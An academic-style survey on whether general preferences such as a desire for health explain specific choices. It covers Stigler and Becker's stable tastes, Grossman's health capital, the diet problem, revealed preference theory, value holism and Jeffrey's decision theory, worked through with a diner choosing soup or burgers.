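Addiction is an awkward case for stable tastes. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste for music appreciation stays the same while he gets better at producing it. Appreciation depends on the hours he listens and on his "music capital", the skill he has built up from earlier listening. If a novice needs four hours of concerts to get as much appreciation as a practised listener gets in one, practice cuts the time needed by three quarters, so he consumes more appreciation.

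Heroin works the opposite way in their model. The user wants euphoria, and past use reduces how much he gets from each dose. Suppose a dose gives 10 units at first and 5 units a year later, so the price of euphoria has doubled. A user who started with one dose and now settles for 8 units takes 1.6 doses. His appetite for heroin seems to have grown, although he is getting less euphoria. Another user, whose demand is more sensitive to price, settles for 4 units and cuts down to 0.8 doses. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes heroin addiction, the reverse of what most people suppose.

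Unlike a bare appeal to changing tastes, this account yields predictions. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce use only a little and mostly take money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one should reduce use a lot. The habit of listening to music should also grow more strongly in the young than in the old, because the old have fewer years left to benefit from the skill they acquire. But Stigler and Becker don't test these predictions. Music capital is also hard to measure except through listening, so we can't tell from concert attendance alone whether someone's skill or taste is growing.

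They explain habits by the cost of searching. If a search for a good supplier costs C, a purchase costs p, and the price at the supplier one has found drifts upwards by a fraction d with each purchase, the cheapest plan is to search again after about

r = √(2C / dp)

purchases. With a search cost of $5, a $10 lunch and a drift of one per cent, r is 10. The diner who orders from the same café ten times running may have no attachment to it at all. Someone who watched only those ten lunches could easily take her order for a basic preference.

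To explain fashion, Stigler and Becker propose that people want social distinction, which comes partly from their surroundings and partly from their own efforts. When other people buy a new style, everyone who hasn't bought it gets less distinction from their surroundings, so they buy it too to make up the loss. Fashions should therefore concentrate in things that other people see and that wear out quickly, such as clothes, and not in car pistons. The concrete preference for a particular style derives from the abstract desire for distinction, which lasts while the clothes that satisfy it change. This explains why the same person can love a coat one year and feel embarrassed by it a few years later.

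Experiments on delay are harder to reconcile with stable tastes. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2017) reviews them and reports that people commonly prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, but switch to a smaller, sooner one as both get closer. On Monday, for example, the diner wants to have soup on Friday, but at noon on Friday she wants the burger. Ainslie compares the effect to an optical illusion that persists after one has understood it, so a lack of information doesn't seem to be the cause. In 1977, Stigler and Becker knew of no significant behaviour that a preference for earlier over later satisfactions had helped to explain. Such a preference helps explain these reversals, though a constant rate of discounting would not produce them.

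### From a long life to a diet

Grossman (1972), in *On the Concept of Health Capital and the Demand for Health*, applied household production to the desires in the soup example. A person starts life with a stock of health, which wears out like a machine and which she can build up by investment. If Hᵢ is the stock in year i, Iᵢ her investment and δᵢ the fraction that wears out, then

Hᵢ₊₁ − Hᵢ = Iᵢ − δᵢHᵢ

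If a person's stock of health is 100 units and depreciates at 5 per cent a year, she must produce 5 units a year to maintain it. When ageing raises the rate to 8 per cent, she must produce 8. She dies when the stock falls to a minimum, Hₘᵢₙ.

In Grossman's model, a person invests in her health using medical care and her own time, and she gets more from both if she is better educated. Diet, exercise, housing, cigarettes and alcohol also affect health, but Grossman concentrates on medical care to keep the model simple. She wants health partly as a basic good, because being ill is unpleasant, and partly as a means, because days of illness leave less time for earning money and for producing everything else she enjoys.

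Grossman works out the theory mainly for the second reason. If the cost of producing health stays constant over time, she invests until

WG / π = r + δ

where G is the number of extra healthy days a year that one more unit of health gives her, W is what she can earn in a day, π is the cost of producing the unit and r is the interest rate. Suppose a unit costs $300 and gives her a fifth of a day, and she earns $150 a day. Her return is $30 a year, or 10 per cent, which is just enough if the interest rate is 4 per cent and 6 per cent of her health wears out each year. If ageing raises the rate of wear to 11 per cent, she needs a return of 15 per cent, and a unit must give her 0.3 days. An extra unit does more for a sick person than for a healthy one, since nobody can have more than 365 healthy days a year. She therefore lets her health decline until an extra unit is worth its cost again.

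As the rate of wear keeps rising, the stock of health eventually falls to the minimum. In this sense, Grossman argues, people choose how long to live, and turn down extra years because they cost too much. He also shows that, under a plausible relation between the stock of health and healthy days, people offset part of the decline by investing more in health as they age. A woman who switches from burgers to soup at sixty may value health as much as she did at thirty.

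She values what happens in each period of her life, and the number of periods follows from how much health she decides to maintain. Her utility function has no separate term for a long life. She wants health because it gives her good days, and she lives longer as a result, whereas in the everyday chain she wants soup for health and health for a long life.

The demand for a food follows from the same reasoning. The most she will pay for one more portion is

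value of the enjoyment + (health the portion adds × value of a unit of health)

If she is investing in health, a unit of health is worth the $300 it costs her to produce. Suppose she believes that a bowl of lentil soup adds 0.01 units, worth $3, and her enjoyment of it is worth another $2.50. She will pay up to $5.50 for the soup. Her enjoyment of a burger is worth $6, but she thinks it destroys 0.005 units of health, worth $1.50, so she will pay up to $4.50. If both cost $4, she buys the soup. If she learns that lentils do nothing for her health, the soup is worth only $2.50 to her and she buys the burger.

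Strulik (2014), in *A Closed-form Solution for the Health Capital Model*, assumes that health declines with age and that a person dies at a lower stock of health than she would need to live for ever. He finds that the model's optimal plan then always implies eternal life. The model therefore fails to explain length of life, which it treats as a choice, although its account of small investments, such as a change of diet, could still be roughly right.

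Psychologists have also questioned whether a distant goal can motivate a choice as immediate as what to have for lunch. In the laboratory, an event that has become rewarding because it predicts food or drink loses its appeal once it stops predicting them. Ainslie argues that if human rewards worked this way, long chains of events leading to a remote or improbable reward should have lost most of their power to motivate. A defender of Grossman can answer that some of the benefit of investing in health arrives within weeks, as days without illness. Grossman's model also predicts that people who expect to die young will invest less in their health, and economists have tested this on people at risk of Huntington's disease.

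### The cheapest adequate diet

George Stigler had already worked out, in 1945, what a person would eat if she wanted nothing from food except adequate nutrition at the lowest cost. His article, "The Cost of Subsistence", took 77 foods and nine requirements for a moderately active man: 3,000 calories a day, 70 grams of protein, and set amounts of calcium, iron, vitamin A, vitamin C, thiamine, riboflavin and niacin. If food j costs pⱼ and contains aᵢⱼ of nutrient i, and bᵢ is the requirement, the problem is to

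minimise p₁x₁ + … + p₇₇x₇₇ subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢ₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i

This resembles Lancaster's problem, with nutrients as the characteristics. Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, reprints the diet that Stigler found for August 1939.

| Food | Amount for a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 |
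| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 |
| Total | | $39.93 |

Stigler had no method for finding the exact minimum, so he used a clever shortcut. The mathematician George Dantzig later invented the simplex method, which solves such problems exactly, and tested it on the diet. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 working days to find the true minimum of $39.69, only 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

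The diets show how completely a preference for a food can depend on something else. Someone who wanted only cheap nutrition would switch foods when prices or nutritional standards changed. At the prices of August 1944, pancake flour and pork liver replaced the beans and milk in Stigler's diet. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) reports that when researchers solved the problem again with 1998 prices and revised nutritional standards, the diet for a man cost $1.78 a day and included oats, peanut butter and more than seven tablespoons of lard.

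Such an eater would also eat very few kinds of food. At least one cheapest diet always contains no more foods than the number of requirements it meets exactly. Using sixteen requirements and July 1975 prices, Bassi (1976) found a cheapest diet of seven foods, including beef kidneys, dried milk and two kinds of flour. It met seven of the requirements exactly.

People spend much more than this. Stigler's diet cost 10.9 cents a day, while the cheapest diet recommended by the government nutritionist Hazel Stiebeling cost between 17.8 and 22.8 cents at 1938 prices. The economist Victor Smith used data on what families bought. According to Locks, Smith's nutrition-only diet for a family in Lansing, Michigan, had six foods and cost 33.6 cents per person a day in 1955. When Smith also required minimum amounts of 41 foods that at least nine in ten families in an expenditure survey had eaten, the diet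 had 62 items and cost 52.3 cents.

Locks measured how much palatability adds to the cost of a diet, using 392 foods from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976. The subsistence diet cost 52 cents a day and had white sugar, brown sugar and margarine at every meal, with chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers at nearly every one. He then limited how often each food could return and required regular servings of meat, fruit and vegetables, as well as milk with cereal and tartar sauce with fish. The resulting diet had 68 foods and cost $1.15 a day, so making it palatable added 63 cents, more than the full cost of the subsistence diet.

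Dantzig's attempt to compute a diet shows what can happen when a utility function leaves out something a person wants. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, so he programmed a computer to find the diet that would make him feel fullest on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of the food without its water. The first diet contained 500 gallons of vinegar because of a false belief about the food, which his data listed as containing no water. After he removed vinegar, the next diet contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. This time the list of what he wanted was incomplete, since he had not included avoiding too much salt.

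A desire for nutrition, even combined with a desire to save money, therefore does not produce what people eat. The derivation view could still be right if the missing desires are general too. At a potluck for nutrition students described by Tufts University (2019), each dish had to be healthy and also serve one of four other abstract aims: convenience, cultural significance, low cost or little environmental harm. But Smith's larger diet resembles a real one because he added the foods that families were already eating. If a model can predict that people eat bread with butter only by requiring it, the model takes a concrete preference as given. Palatability may not explain all the extra spending either. Foytik's *The Economy Diet* found that diets which met nutritional standards and selected palatability requirements still cost much less than the low-cost food plans offered to the poor.

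Economists now use the diet problem mostly for other purposes. Wallingford and Masters (2025) mention its role in measuring poverty, where the cost of an adequate diet serves as a minimum standard whether or not anyone wants to eat that diet.

To predict purchases, economists have to estimate how much people care about each characteristic. Pierre Dubois, Rachel Griffith and Aviv Nevo did this in *Do Prices and Attributes Explain International Differences in Food Purchases?* (2014), using records of household food purchases in the United States, France and Britain. Their model allows households to care about both nutrients and the foods themselves. The researchers estimated demand for both, then calculated what each country's households would buy given another country's prices and the nutritional make-up of its foods. Prices and nutritional make-up explained some differences, such as the calorie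 gap between American and French households, but many differences in the mix of foods and nutrients people bought also depended on preferences that varied between countries.

That counts against the claim that tastes are alike everywhere. Stigler and Becker could reply that what looks like a French preference may partly reflect cooking skills or the cost of time, which they treat as inputs. To be convincing, they would need to measure skills and time and show that these explain the remaining differences.

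### When prices depend on tastes

In *The Relevance of the Household Production Function and Its Implications for the Allocation of Time* (1975), Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter objected to the use of shadow prices. Becker's approach separates tastes from prices, so economists can hold tastes fixed and explain behaviour by prices. The separation works if each activity produces a single commodity and doubling all the inputs doubles the output. But many activities produce two things at once. An hour of cooking produces a meal and may also be a pleasure or a chore, so an economist can't calculate the meal's shadow price without knowing how the cook feels about the hour.

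The soup, burgers and stew illustrate the problem, since each food provides both nourishment and flavour. Suppose a portion of stew costs $4 and a portion of either of the others costs $5. A diner who leans towards nourishment buys soup and stew. To get one more unit of nourishment with the same flavour, she buys half a portion more soup and a quarter of a portion less stew, which costs her an extra $1.50. A diner who leans towards flavour buys burgers and stew. For the same gain, she buys three quarters of a portion more stew and half a portion less of burgers, which costs her an extra 50 cents. Both face the same food prices, but extra nourishment costs the first diner three times as much, only because their tastes differ. An economist who explained their diets by the price of nourishment would unknowingly be explaining them by their tastes.

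Grossman acknowledges in a footnote that diet and housing produce other commodities besides health, which was one reason he concentrated on medical care. The objection therefore applies fully to food. Economists can avoid it by working out demand from shop prices, wages and the production function, without using shadow prices as explanations. The diner's preference for soup still derives from her preferences for nourishment and flavour, but the economist can no longer take a difference in the shadow price of nourishment as evidence that two people have the same tastes.

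### Keeping tastes fixed

A different objection is that stable tastes are too easy to defend. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2008) examines Becker's thesis that fixed and universal tastes, together with the maximisation of expected utility, provide a general framework for explaining behaviour. He compares models that differ in what they allow to change.

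| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | None of the three |

Suppose the diner gives up burgers after reading an article about a medical trial. Under classical conditioning, she already thought that such a result would make burgers look dangerous, and she has now learnt the result. Under Jeffrey conditioning, she may also have changed her mind about how dangerous burgers are without learning any fact that settles the question. Only generalised conditioning allows that the article may have made her care more about staying alive.

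A theorist who insists that desires are fixed has to find a change of belief behind every change of preference, and may have to invent one. If a diner switches from burgers to soup only because she has come to value each year of life more, the theorist has to say that she now thinks burgers are more dangerous. This would explain what she ordered, but it is false. Her bets on the next medical trial on burgers might expose the error, since her odds should be the same as before. The theorist could then look for another hidden change, perhaps in her skill at enjoying soup.

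Describing outcomes in more detail is another way to keep tastes fixed. On this approach, the sociable person who lost interest in company after a death in the family had a single ranking all along, with a party in good spirits above an evening at home and a party in mourning below it. This description is reasonable, because grief does change what a party is like. But the same method would turn the diner's reversal between Monday and Friday into a stable preference for "soup, as seen from Monday" and "a burger, as seen from Friday at noon". With enough detail, no two choices involve the same outcomes, so no behaviour could show that a taste had changed. Dietrich and List's objections to explaining every preference change by information also apply to this strategy. They prefer to let the salient properties vary.

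Stigler and Becker have a partial defence, because they do not allow themselves every redescription. A theorist who says that a listener's skill has grown must also expect that skill to vary with age and education, and to reduce the hours of listening needed for the same appreciation. Adding "as seen from Friday at noon" to the description of an outcome commits the theorist to no such predictions. Unlimited redescription also makes the basic preferences less general. Stigler and Becker began with a few general tastes, such as those for health, distinction and music appreciation. If the only stable ranking is of lunches described down to the hour and the diner's mood, the basic preferences are more concrete than the choices they were meant to explain.

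## The view that preferences between complete options come first

Many economists and philosophers start from preferences between complete options and treat general preferences as statements about them. On their view, a woman choosing lunch ranks particular lunches, each described in every respect that matters to her, and "she prefers health to pleasure" is true if that ranking has a certain pattern. The general preference is not why she orders the lentil soup. Some of these theorists take the ranking to be a record of her choices, and others take it to be a state of her mind.

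### Starting from choices

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to start economics anew, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Economists then widely thought that nobody could measure utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson therefore wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on what people buy, without mentioning what they feel.

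His main restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she will buy the second only when she can't afford the first. For example, if she buys basket A, with four soups and one burger, when she could have afforded basket B, with one soup and three burgers, she will buy B only when she can't afford A.

| Week | Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B |
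|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup $5, burger $5 | $25 | $20 |
| 2 | Soup $6, burger $4 | $28 | $18 |
| 3 | Soup $4, burger $6 | $22 | $22 |

In week 1 she has $25 and buys A, which "reveals" a preference for A over B. In week 2 she has $20 and buys B, which is consistent because she can't afford A. If she has $22 in week 3 and buys B when she could afford A, she violates the axiom.

The weak axiom rules out contradictions only between pairs of baskets, so a shopper can obey it and still choose basket A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to rule out such cycles of any length, and showed that a shopper who obeys the stronger version buys what someone maximising a utility function would buy. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists use such functions to predict what people will buy in situations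 nobody has observed yet, and they need not assume that the functions describe anything in the shopper's head.

Beck separates these tools from two claims people often attach to them, that economists should use only choices as evidence and that a preference is just a pattern of choices. An economist can use Afriat's method and reject both claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson in defining preferences by choices, but Beck thinks the definition still has considerable influence among them.

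In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended leaving psychology out of economics, in response to researchers who wanted to revise the field in light of brain research. They argued that economic models contain no assumptions about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them. If a scan showed that a diner thinks only of cumin when she orders soup, a model that gives healthy dishes a higher utility could still be correct, as long as it predicted her orders.

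The blog post *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* accepts the principle behind this argument, that evidence about one subject cannot disprove a claim about a different one, just as a discovery about cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But economists and psychologists both try to predict what people will order for lunch, so their subjects are not as separate as cats and primes. A brain scan might also help an economist choose between two utility functions that fit all of a person's past orders but predict different next orders.

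### False beliefs and outcomes nobody can choose

Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. If preferring something just means choosing it, then Sam prefers wasabi, but that preference is a poor guide to what she will eat next. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that we can infer a person's preferences from her choices only if we know what she believes.

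Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options. Sam chose what she believed was avocado cream, and on this view her preference is still only her choice between options described that way. Thoma adds that the description should include any feature that the person believes an option has and that affects her choices.

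Beck objects that this rule reintroduces motives. A diner may believe that today's soup is vegan and that it comes in a white bowl. The theorist includes only the first feature because only that one affects the diner's order, and the obvious explanation is that the diner cares about it and not about the bowl. Thoma can reply that the theorist need only observe that the diner's order changes when the soup contains meat. That observation is enough to apply the rule, but it doesn't explain why the rule includes some features and not others.

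People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. The encyclopedia's example is a lottery, where the buyer of a ticket prefers winning to losing but cannot choose to win. Savage's model requires such preferences between outcomes. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already use other evidence. A defender of the choice-based view can appeal to what a person would choose if she could, but preferences are then dispositions rather than records of behaviour.

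### Coffee on one day and tea on the next

Thoma has also argued that people who want psychological explanations should still interpret the preferences in decision models as choices. In her example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both drinks were available on both days. He knows that she likes the taste of coffee better but wanted to stay calm on the second day because she had an important meeting.

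If the flatmate's model of her choices includes only the outcomes "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", she seems to prefer each to the other. To make her choices consistent, he has to include the meeting in the outcomes, along with anything else that might affect what she drinks. This is why preferences in decision models are so much more detailed than ordinary wants.

Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to anything so detailed. For example, on a free morning she is half asleep, thinks of coffee and makes some. If she had had a meeting, she would have thought of her nerves and made tea. Her choices fit a consistent ranking of detailed outcomes, but she has never ranked them. Thoma finds support in psychological theories of choice such as decision field theory, in which people consider one aspect of an option at a time and decide once the accumulated evaluation passes a threshold,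 so they may never evaluate the option as a whole.

Thoma also thinks that a detailed preference would explain very little. A child might swap one picture card for another and say she did it because she preferred the new one. Adults would learn almost nothing from this, because they want to know whether the new card is prettier, completes a set or helps in a game. They could not learn this from a full description of the card, because it would not separate the features she chose the card for from the ones she put up with.

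So Thoma puts complete options first only in the formal model. In her account of the mind, general attitudes come first. She holds that any attitudes people form to detailed outcomes rest at least partly on general ones, such as a liking for the taste of coffee, and she notes that Pettit goes further and says that they rest on them entirely. The model is useful because it displays patterns from which an observer can infer the general attitudes. (The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has proposed a construction for this step.)

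The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who takes preferences to be mental, replies that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. The flatmate sees only coffee on one day and tea on the next, and has to add the meeting to the description of the options himself. Someone who takes preferences to be mental can add it in the same way, and can treat perfect consistency across situations as an idealisation.

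Beck replies that a preference can be whatever mechanism leads Thoma to choose coffee on free days and tea on meeting days, including any parts she is unaware of. It need not be a conscious verdict on a detailed outcome. Thoma anticipates this reply and grants that some unconscious weighing may occur. But she sees no reason to think that the weighing produces a preference which then produces the choice, when it could produce the choice directly. If she is right, the most detailed preferences are the ones that can most easily be left out of psychological explanations.

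### Mental preferences that take everything into account

For Hausman, a preference is a "total comparative evaluation". It is comparative because it ranks alternatives against each other, and total because it reflects everything the person considers relevant, including her moral commitments. Suppose a diner says she would prefer the burger but has promised her doctor to eat soup. In Hausman's sense she prefers the soup, because the promise counts too. A ranking of lunches by taste alone is a partial evaluation. Beck points out that nobody with true beliefs can choose against a preference of Hausman's kind.

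Hausman defends this as the concept that economists use, since they explain choices only by preferences, beliefs and constraints. Erik Angner disagrees, arguing in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that preferences in economics need no such explicit definition. Even if Hausman is right about the concept, total preferences need not be basic. Hausman allows that people form them by weighing many considerations, and says that economists leave this weighing out of their models. Writers who recognise partial preferences usually hold that these determine the total ones.

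It is harder to get from partial preferences to total ones than one might expect. Suppose a diner ranks three dishes in three respects:

| Respect | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Soup | Stew | Burger |
| Taste | Burger | Soup | Stew |
| Price | Stew | Burger | Soup |

If she always takes the dish that ranks higher in two of the three respects, she prefers soup to stew, stew to burger and burger to soup. Each partial ranking is consistent, but the total ranking is circular. According to the encyclopedia, Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule that meets four plausible conditions can turn partial rankings into a complete and consistent total ranking.

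A defender of the derivation view can avoid cyclic preferences by using more than rankings. If the diner cares about each respect to a definite degree, she can add up each dish's scores, as in Keeney and Raiffa's model, and preferences based on the totals cannot be cyclic. But the theorist then has to assume that the diner has those degrees of concern, while someone who starts from total preferences has to assume only that she ranks the dishes.

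That assumption becomes harder to meet as options multiply. Ten features that a lunch either has or lacks make 1,024 possible lunches and 523,776 pairs to compare. Hausman himself says a complete ranking would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement" and treats it as an idealisation. New dishes such as the jackfruit stew are a further difficulty, since a diner can rank them only after hearing what they are like.

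### Comparing like with like

Someone who says she would rather have a dog than a cat may mean that she prefers having a dog and no cat to having a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like to have both. General preferences are ambiguous in this way because the things they compare do not exclude each other. Logicians such as von Wright and Sven Ove Hansson remove the ambiguity by starting with preferences between complete alternatives, which do exclude each other, and using these to define general preferences. Philosophers call this approach value holism.

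In von Wright's 1972 version the alternatives are whole possible worlds. Others have argued for smaller alternatives, which cover every aspect under consideration but not every aspect that someone might have considered. Hansson's recipe works for either kind. A function f takes two general descriptions, p and q, and selects the pairs of complete alternatives that matter for comparing them. Then

p ≽ q if and only if A ≽ B for every pair ⟨A, B⟩ in f(p, q)

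Everything depends on f. To compare p and q with other things equal, f should select pairs that are alike in all other respects. Suppose a diner cares only whether her lunch is healthy and whether it is tasty, and her utilities are these:

| | Tasty | Bland |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 4 |
| Unhealthy | 7 | 1 |

We can tell whether she prefers healthy lunches to unhealthy ones by comparing lunches that taste the same. She does, because the healthy lunch scores higher both when the two are tasty (10 to 7) and when they are bland (4 to 1). We can tell whether she prefers health to pleasure by comparing a healthy, bland lunch with an unhealthy, tasty one. She ranks the tasty one higher (7 to 4), so she prefers pleasure to health, although health always raises a lunch's score.

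The recipe requires A to be at least as good as B in every selected pair, so one exception rules out a general preference. If the diner likes an unhealthy lunch better on her birthday, and the descriptions include the date, then by this recipe she does not prefer healthy lunches to unhealthy ones. In ordinary speech, people would still say that she prefers healthy food. A theorist can change f to ignore unusual days, but then has to decide which days are unusual.

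The theorist also has to decide which other things to hold equal. Suppose the diner wants health only because it prolongs life. She is indifferent between a healthy and an unhealthy diet if the lives that follow are equally long, but she prefers the healthy one if the length of life varies with the diet. The value holist can therefore distinguish what someone wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means, without taking any general desire as a starting point. However, the diner must then have preferences between lives that she will never be offered, such as one in which a terrible diet does not shorten her life.

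A defender of the derivation view can accept all the comparisons in the table and explain the pattern they form. Health adds 3 to a lunch's utility and taste adds 6, whatever else is true of the lunch, so three numbers (1, 3 and 6) are enough to calculate all four utilities. With ten features, eleven numbers would be enough for 1,024. If the diner ranked each lunch separately, such a regular pattern would be a remarkable coincidence. A value holist can agree that the pattern has a cause but deny that the cause is a preference. It could be a habit, or a bodily reaction to certain foods.

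### Jeffrey's averages

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) connects general and specific preferences in a different way. He gives every proposition a desirability, V, which is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. For the diner,

V(healthy) = P(tasty | healthy) × V(healthy and tasty) + P(bland | healthy) × V(healthy and bland)

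Suppose she doesn't know what the canteen will serve tomorrow. Her utilities are the ones in the last table, and her probabilities are 0.2 for a healthy and tasty lunch, 0.3 for healthy and bland, 0.4 for unhealthy and tasty, and 0.1 for unhealthy and bland. Then

V(healthy) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.5 = 6.4

V(unhealthy) = (0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.5 = 5.8

She prefers the proposition that lunch will be healthy. Then she hears that the canteen has a new cook who is bad with vegetables, and the first two probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.4. The desirability of "healthy" falls to (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 4) / 0.5 = 5.2, while "unhealthy" stays at 5.8. Her general preference has reversed, although all four specific utilities are unchanged. She would still choose a healthy lunch over an unhealthy one that tasted just as good.

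The reversal makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. After the change of cook, the news that lunch will be healthy also indicates that it will probably be bland. The reversal doesn't show that she cares less about her health. Thoma similarly says that preferences between simple propositions in Jeffrey's theory differ from the general attitudes people cite in everyday explanations.

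Ranking health and pleasure by their averages can also give a different result from comparing like with like. Suppose nearly all the canteen's healthy dishes are tasty, and the four probabilities are 0.3, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.15. "Healthy" then scores about 9.1 and "tasty" about 8.1. The diner would rather hear that lunch is healthy than that it is tasty, yet she would take an unhealthy, tasty lunch over a healthy, bland one. A general preference in Jeffrey's sense mixes what she wants with what she expects, so it is a poor candidate for a basic preference.

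The averaging formula works in both directions, so it does not make the specific preferences basic either. Under the first set of probabilities, a healthy lunch has a two-fifths chance of being tasty. If "healthy" scores 6.4 and "healthy and tasty" scores 10, then "healthy and bland" must score (6.4 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.6 = 4. The theory also does not need any completely specific alternatives. In the mathematics that Ethan Bolker supplied for it, every proposition with positive probability divides into more specific ones, as "healthy and tasty" divides into soup with cumin and soup without. Jeffrey's theory fits the view that complete options come first only with the added claim that the more specific preferences explain the more general ones.

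### Whether a summary can explain a choice

If preferring the soup is the same as choosing it, then saying that a woman chose the soup because she preferred it only means that she chose it because she chose it. Philosophers have pressed this objection against revealed preference more than any other except the one about beliefs. The economist Ken Binmore accepts the point but does not regard it as an objection. He calls the claim that someone chooses an option because its utility is higher the "Causal Utility Fallacy", and he thinks the theory is meant to predict choices.

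Other defenders think that a summary can explain what it summarizes. In 1949 the economist Ian Little compared it to a map of England, which mapmakers draw only from the terrain but which still explains it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, develops the idea that explaining means unifying. A diner's order of soup on Tuesday is less puzzling once we know that she orders the healthiest dish wherever she goes. But different causes can produce the same pattern. A diner who keeps going back to one café may love its food or may only want to avoid searching for another, and the pattern alone does not show which.

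In a later paper, *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), Vredenburgh argues that behavioural dispositions can be causes. Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Members of two groups occupy the cells of a grid, and each moves if the share of neighbours from their own group falls below a threshold. The groups end up mixed at random if the threshold is under a third and segregated if it is over a third. The model does not specify whether people move out of fear, habit or a wish for familiar company. Changing the threshold changes the outcome, so on a common theory of causation the disposition to move helps to cause the segregation. Vredenburgh adds that when different motives would have had the same effect, the disposition can explain the outcome better than the motives do.

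This answer works well for explaining a neighbourhood or a café's sales of lentil soup, but explaining a single diner's choice leads back towards desires. We want to know what she would order if she learnt that lentils did nothing for her health. We would predict this wrongly if we assumed only that she was disposed to order lentil soup, and correctly if we assumed she was disposed to order whatever she believed to be healthy. On the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, the second disposition is hard to distinguish from a general desire for health.

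Beck uses an imagined experiment to challenge the view that preferences are nothing but choices. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. Suppose an experimenter interferes with her hand so that she picks up the tea, and changes nothing else about her. If her preferences were nothing but her choices, her choice between the coin tosses should also change. It would not, because whatever makes her like coffee still affects what she chooses. A theorist can avoid this result by identifying the preference with the underlying disposition, but Beck then asks how this view still differs from treating the preference as a mental state.

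Preferences as Hausman understands them are mental states, so they can cause choices without circularity. They still explain little when the theorist has only one choice to explain, as with the child's answer about her card. Beck thinks they explain more when there are many choices. Suppose an observer sees Thoma only on free days and assigns coffee a higher utility than tea on every occasion. This accurately summarizes what he has seen, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, because it wrongly implies that she will drink coffee before a meeting. The claim about the mechanism therefore has content beyond the choices on which it was based.

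But a claim about what someone desires can fit their choices and still be false. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, remark that one can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also mention that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. A theorist can make these choices consistent by counting the pleasure of a bargain as part of the outcome. However, if everything that influences a choice counts as part of the outcome, utility becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and it no longer separates what people value from what keeps them from pursuing it. A dieter who gives in and eats a burger would then have preferred, all things considered, to eat it. To say that she acted against something she cares about more, the theorist needs to attribute to her a desire for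 health that is distinct from her ranking of lunches.

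## The view that there is no fixed set of basic preferences

A desire for health may be more than a summary of what someone chooses to eat without being more basic than those choices. Some philosophers hold that preferences support one another in a network, so a person may give up any desire, including the desire for health, because of her other desires. Some psychologists hold that people often have no preference until they must state one or choose, and that they then construct one on the spot.

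### Preferences that no news could change

In a 2008 book, Ken Binmore defended a rule he called Aesop's principle, after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. It requires a person to keep her preferences, her beliefs and her view of what is feasible independent of one another. The rule would be absurd if it covered all preferences, since a diner who hears that the fish has gone bad ought to stop preferring it. In *Framing Decision Problems*, part of a draft of his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley takes Binmore to mean only intrinsic preferences. Binmore defines these as preferences that no event would change. Bradley amends the definition to preferences that nothing the person could learn would change, because a blow to the head might change any preference.

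Bradley sees no reason to believe that people have a fixed set of basic preferences. They want health, wealth and good looks in most circumstances, but not if these would make others envious enough to kill them, or would come at the cost of great suffering. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry, he says, depends on beliefs. He doesn't say which beliefs, but a woman who learnt that the chocolate contained nuts she is allergic to would ask for strawberry. He adds that expected utility theory does not need intrinsic preferences. It requires people's preferences between actions to fit the value they attach to the consequences, and that value can be conditional and open to revision.

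These examples show that preferences depend on beliefs, not that they depend on other preferences. Binmore's test is stricter than the one that matters here, which is whether a preference depends on another preference. Strohmaier and Messerli can accept all the examples, because they expect news to change some fundamental preferences. Bradley himself mentions a person who prefers chocolate to strawberry simply because it is chocolate, and not for the taste. This preference is basic because it does not depend on any other, even if news of an allergy would end it.

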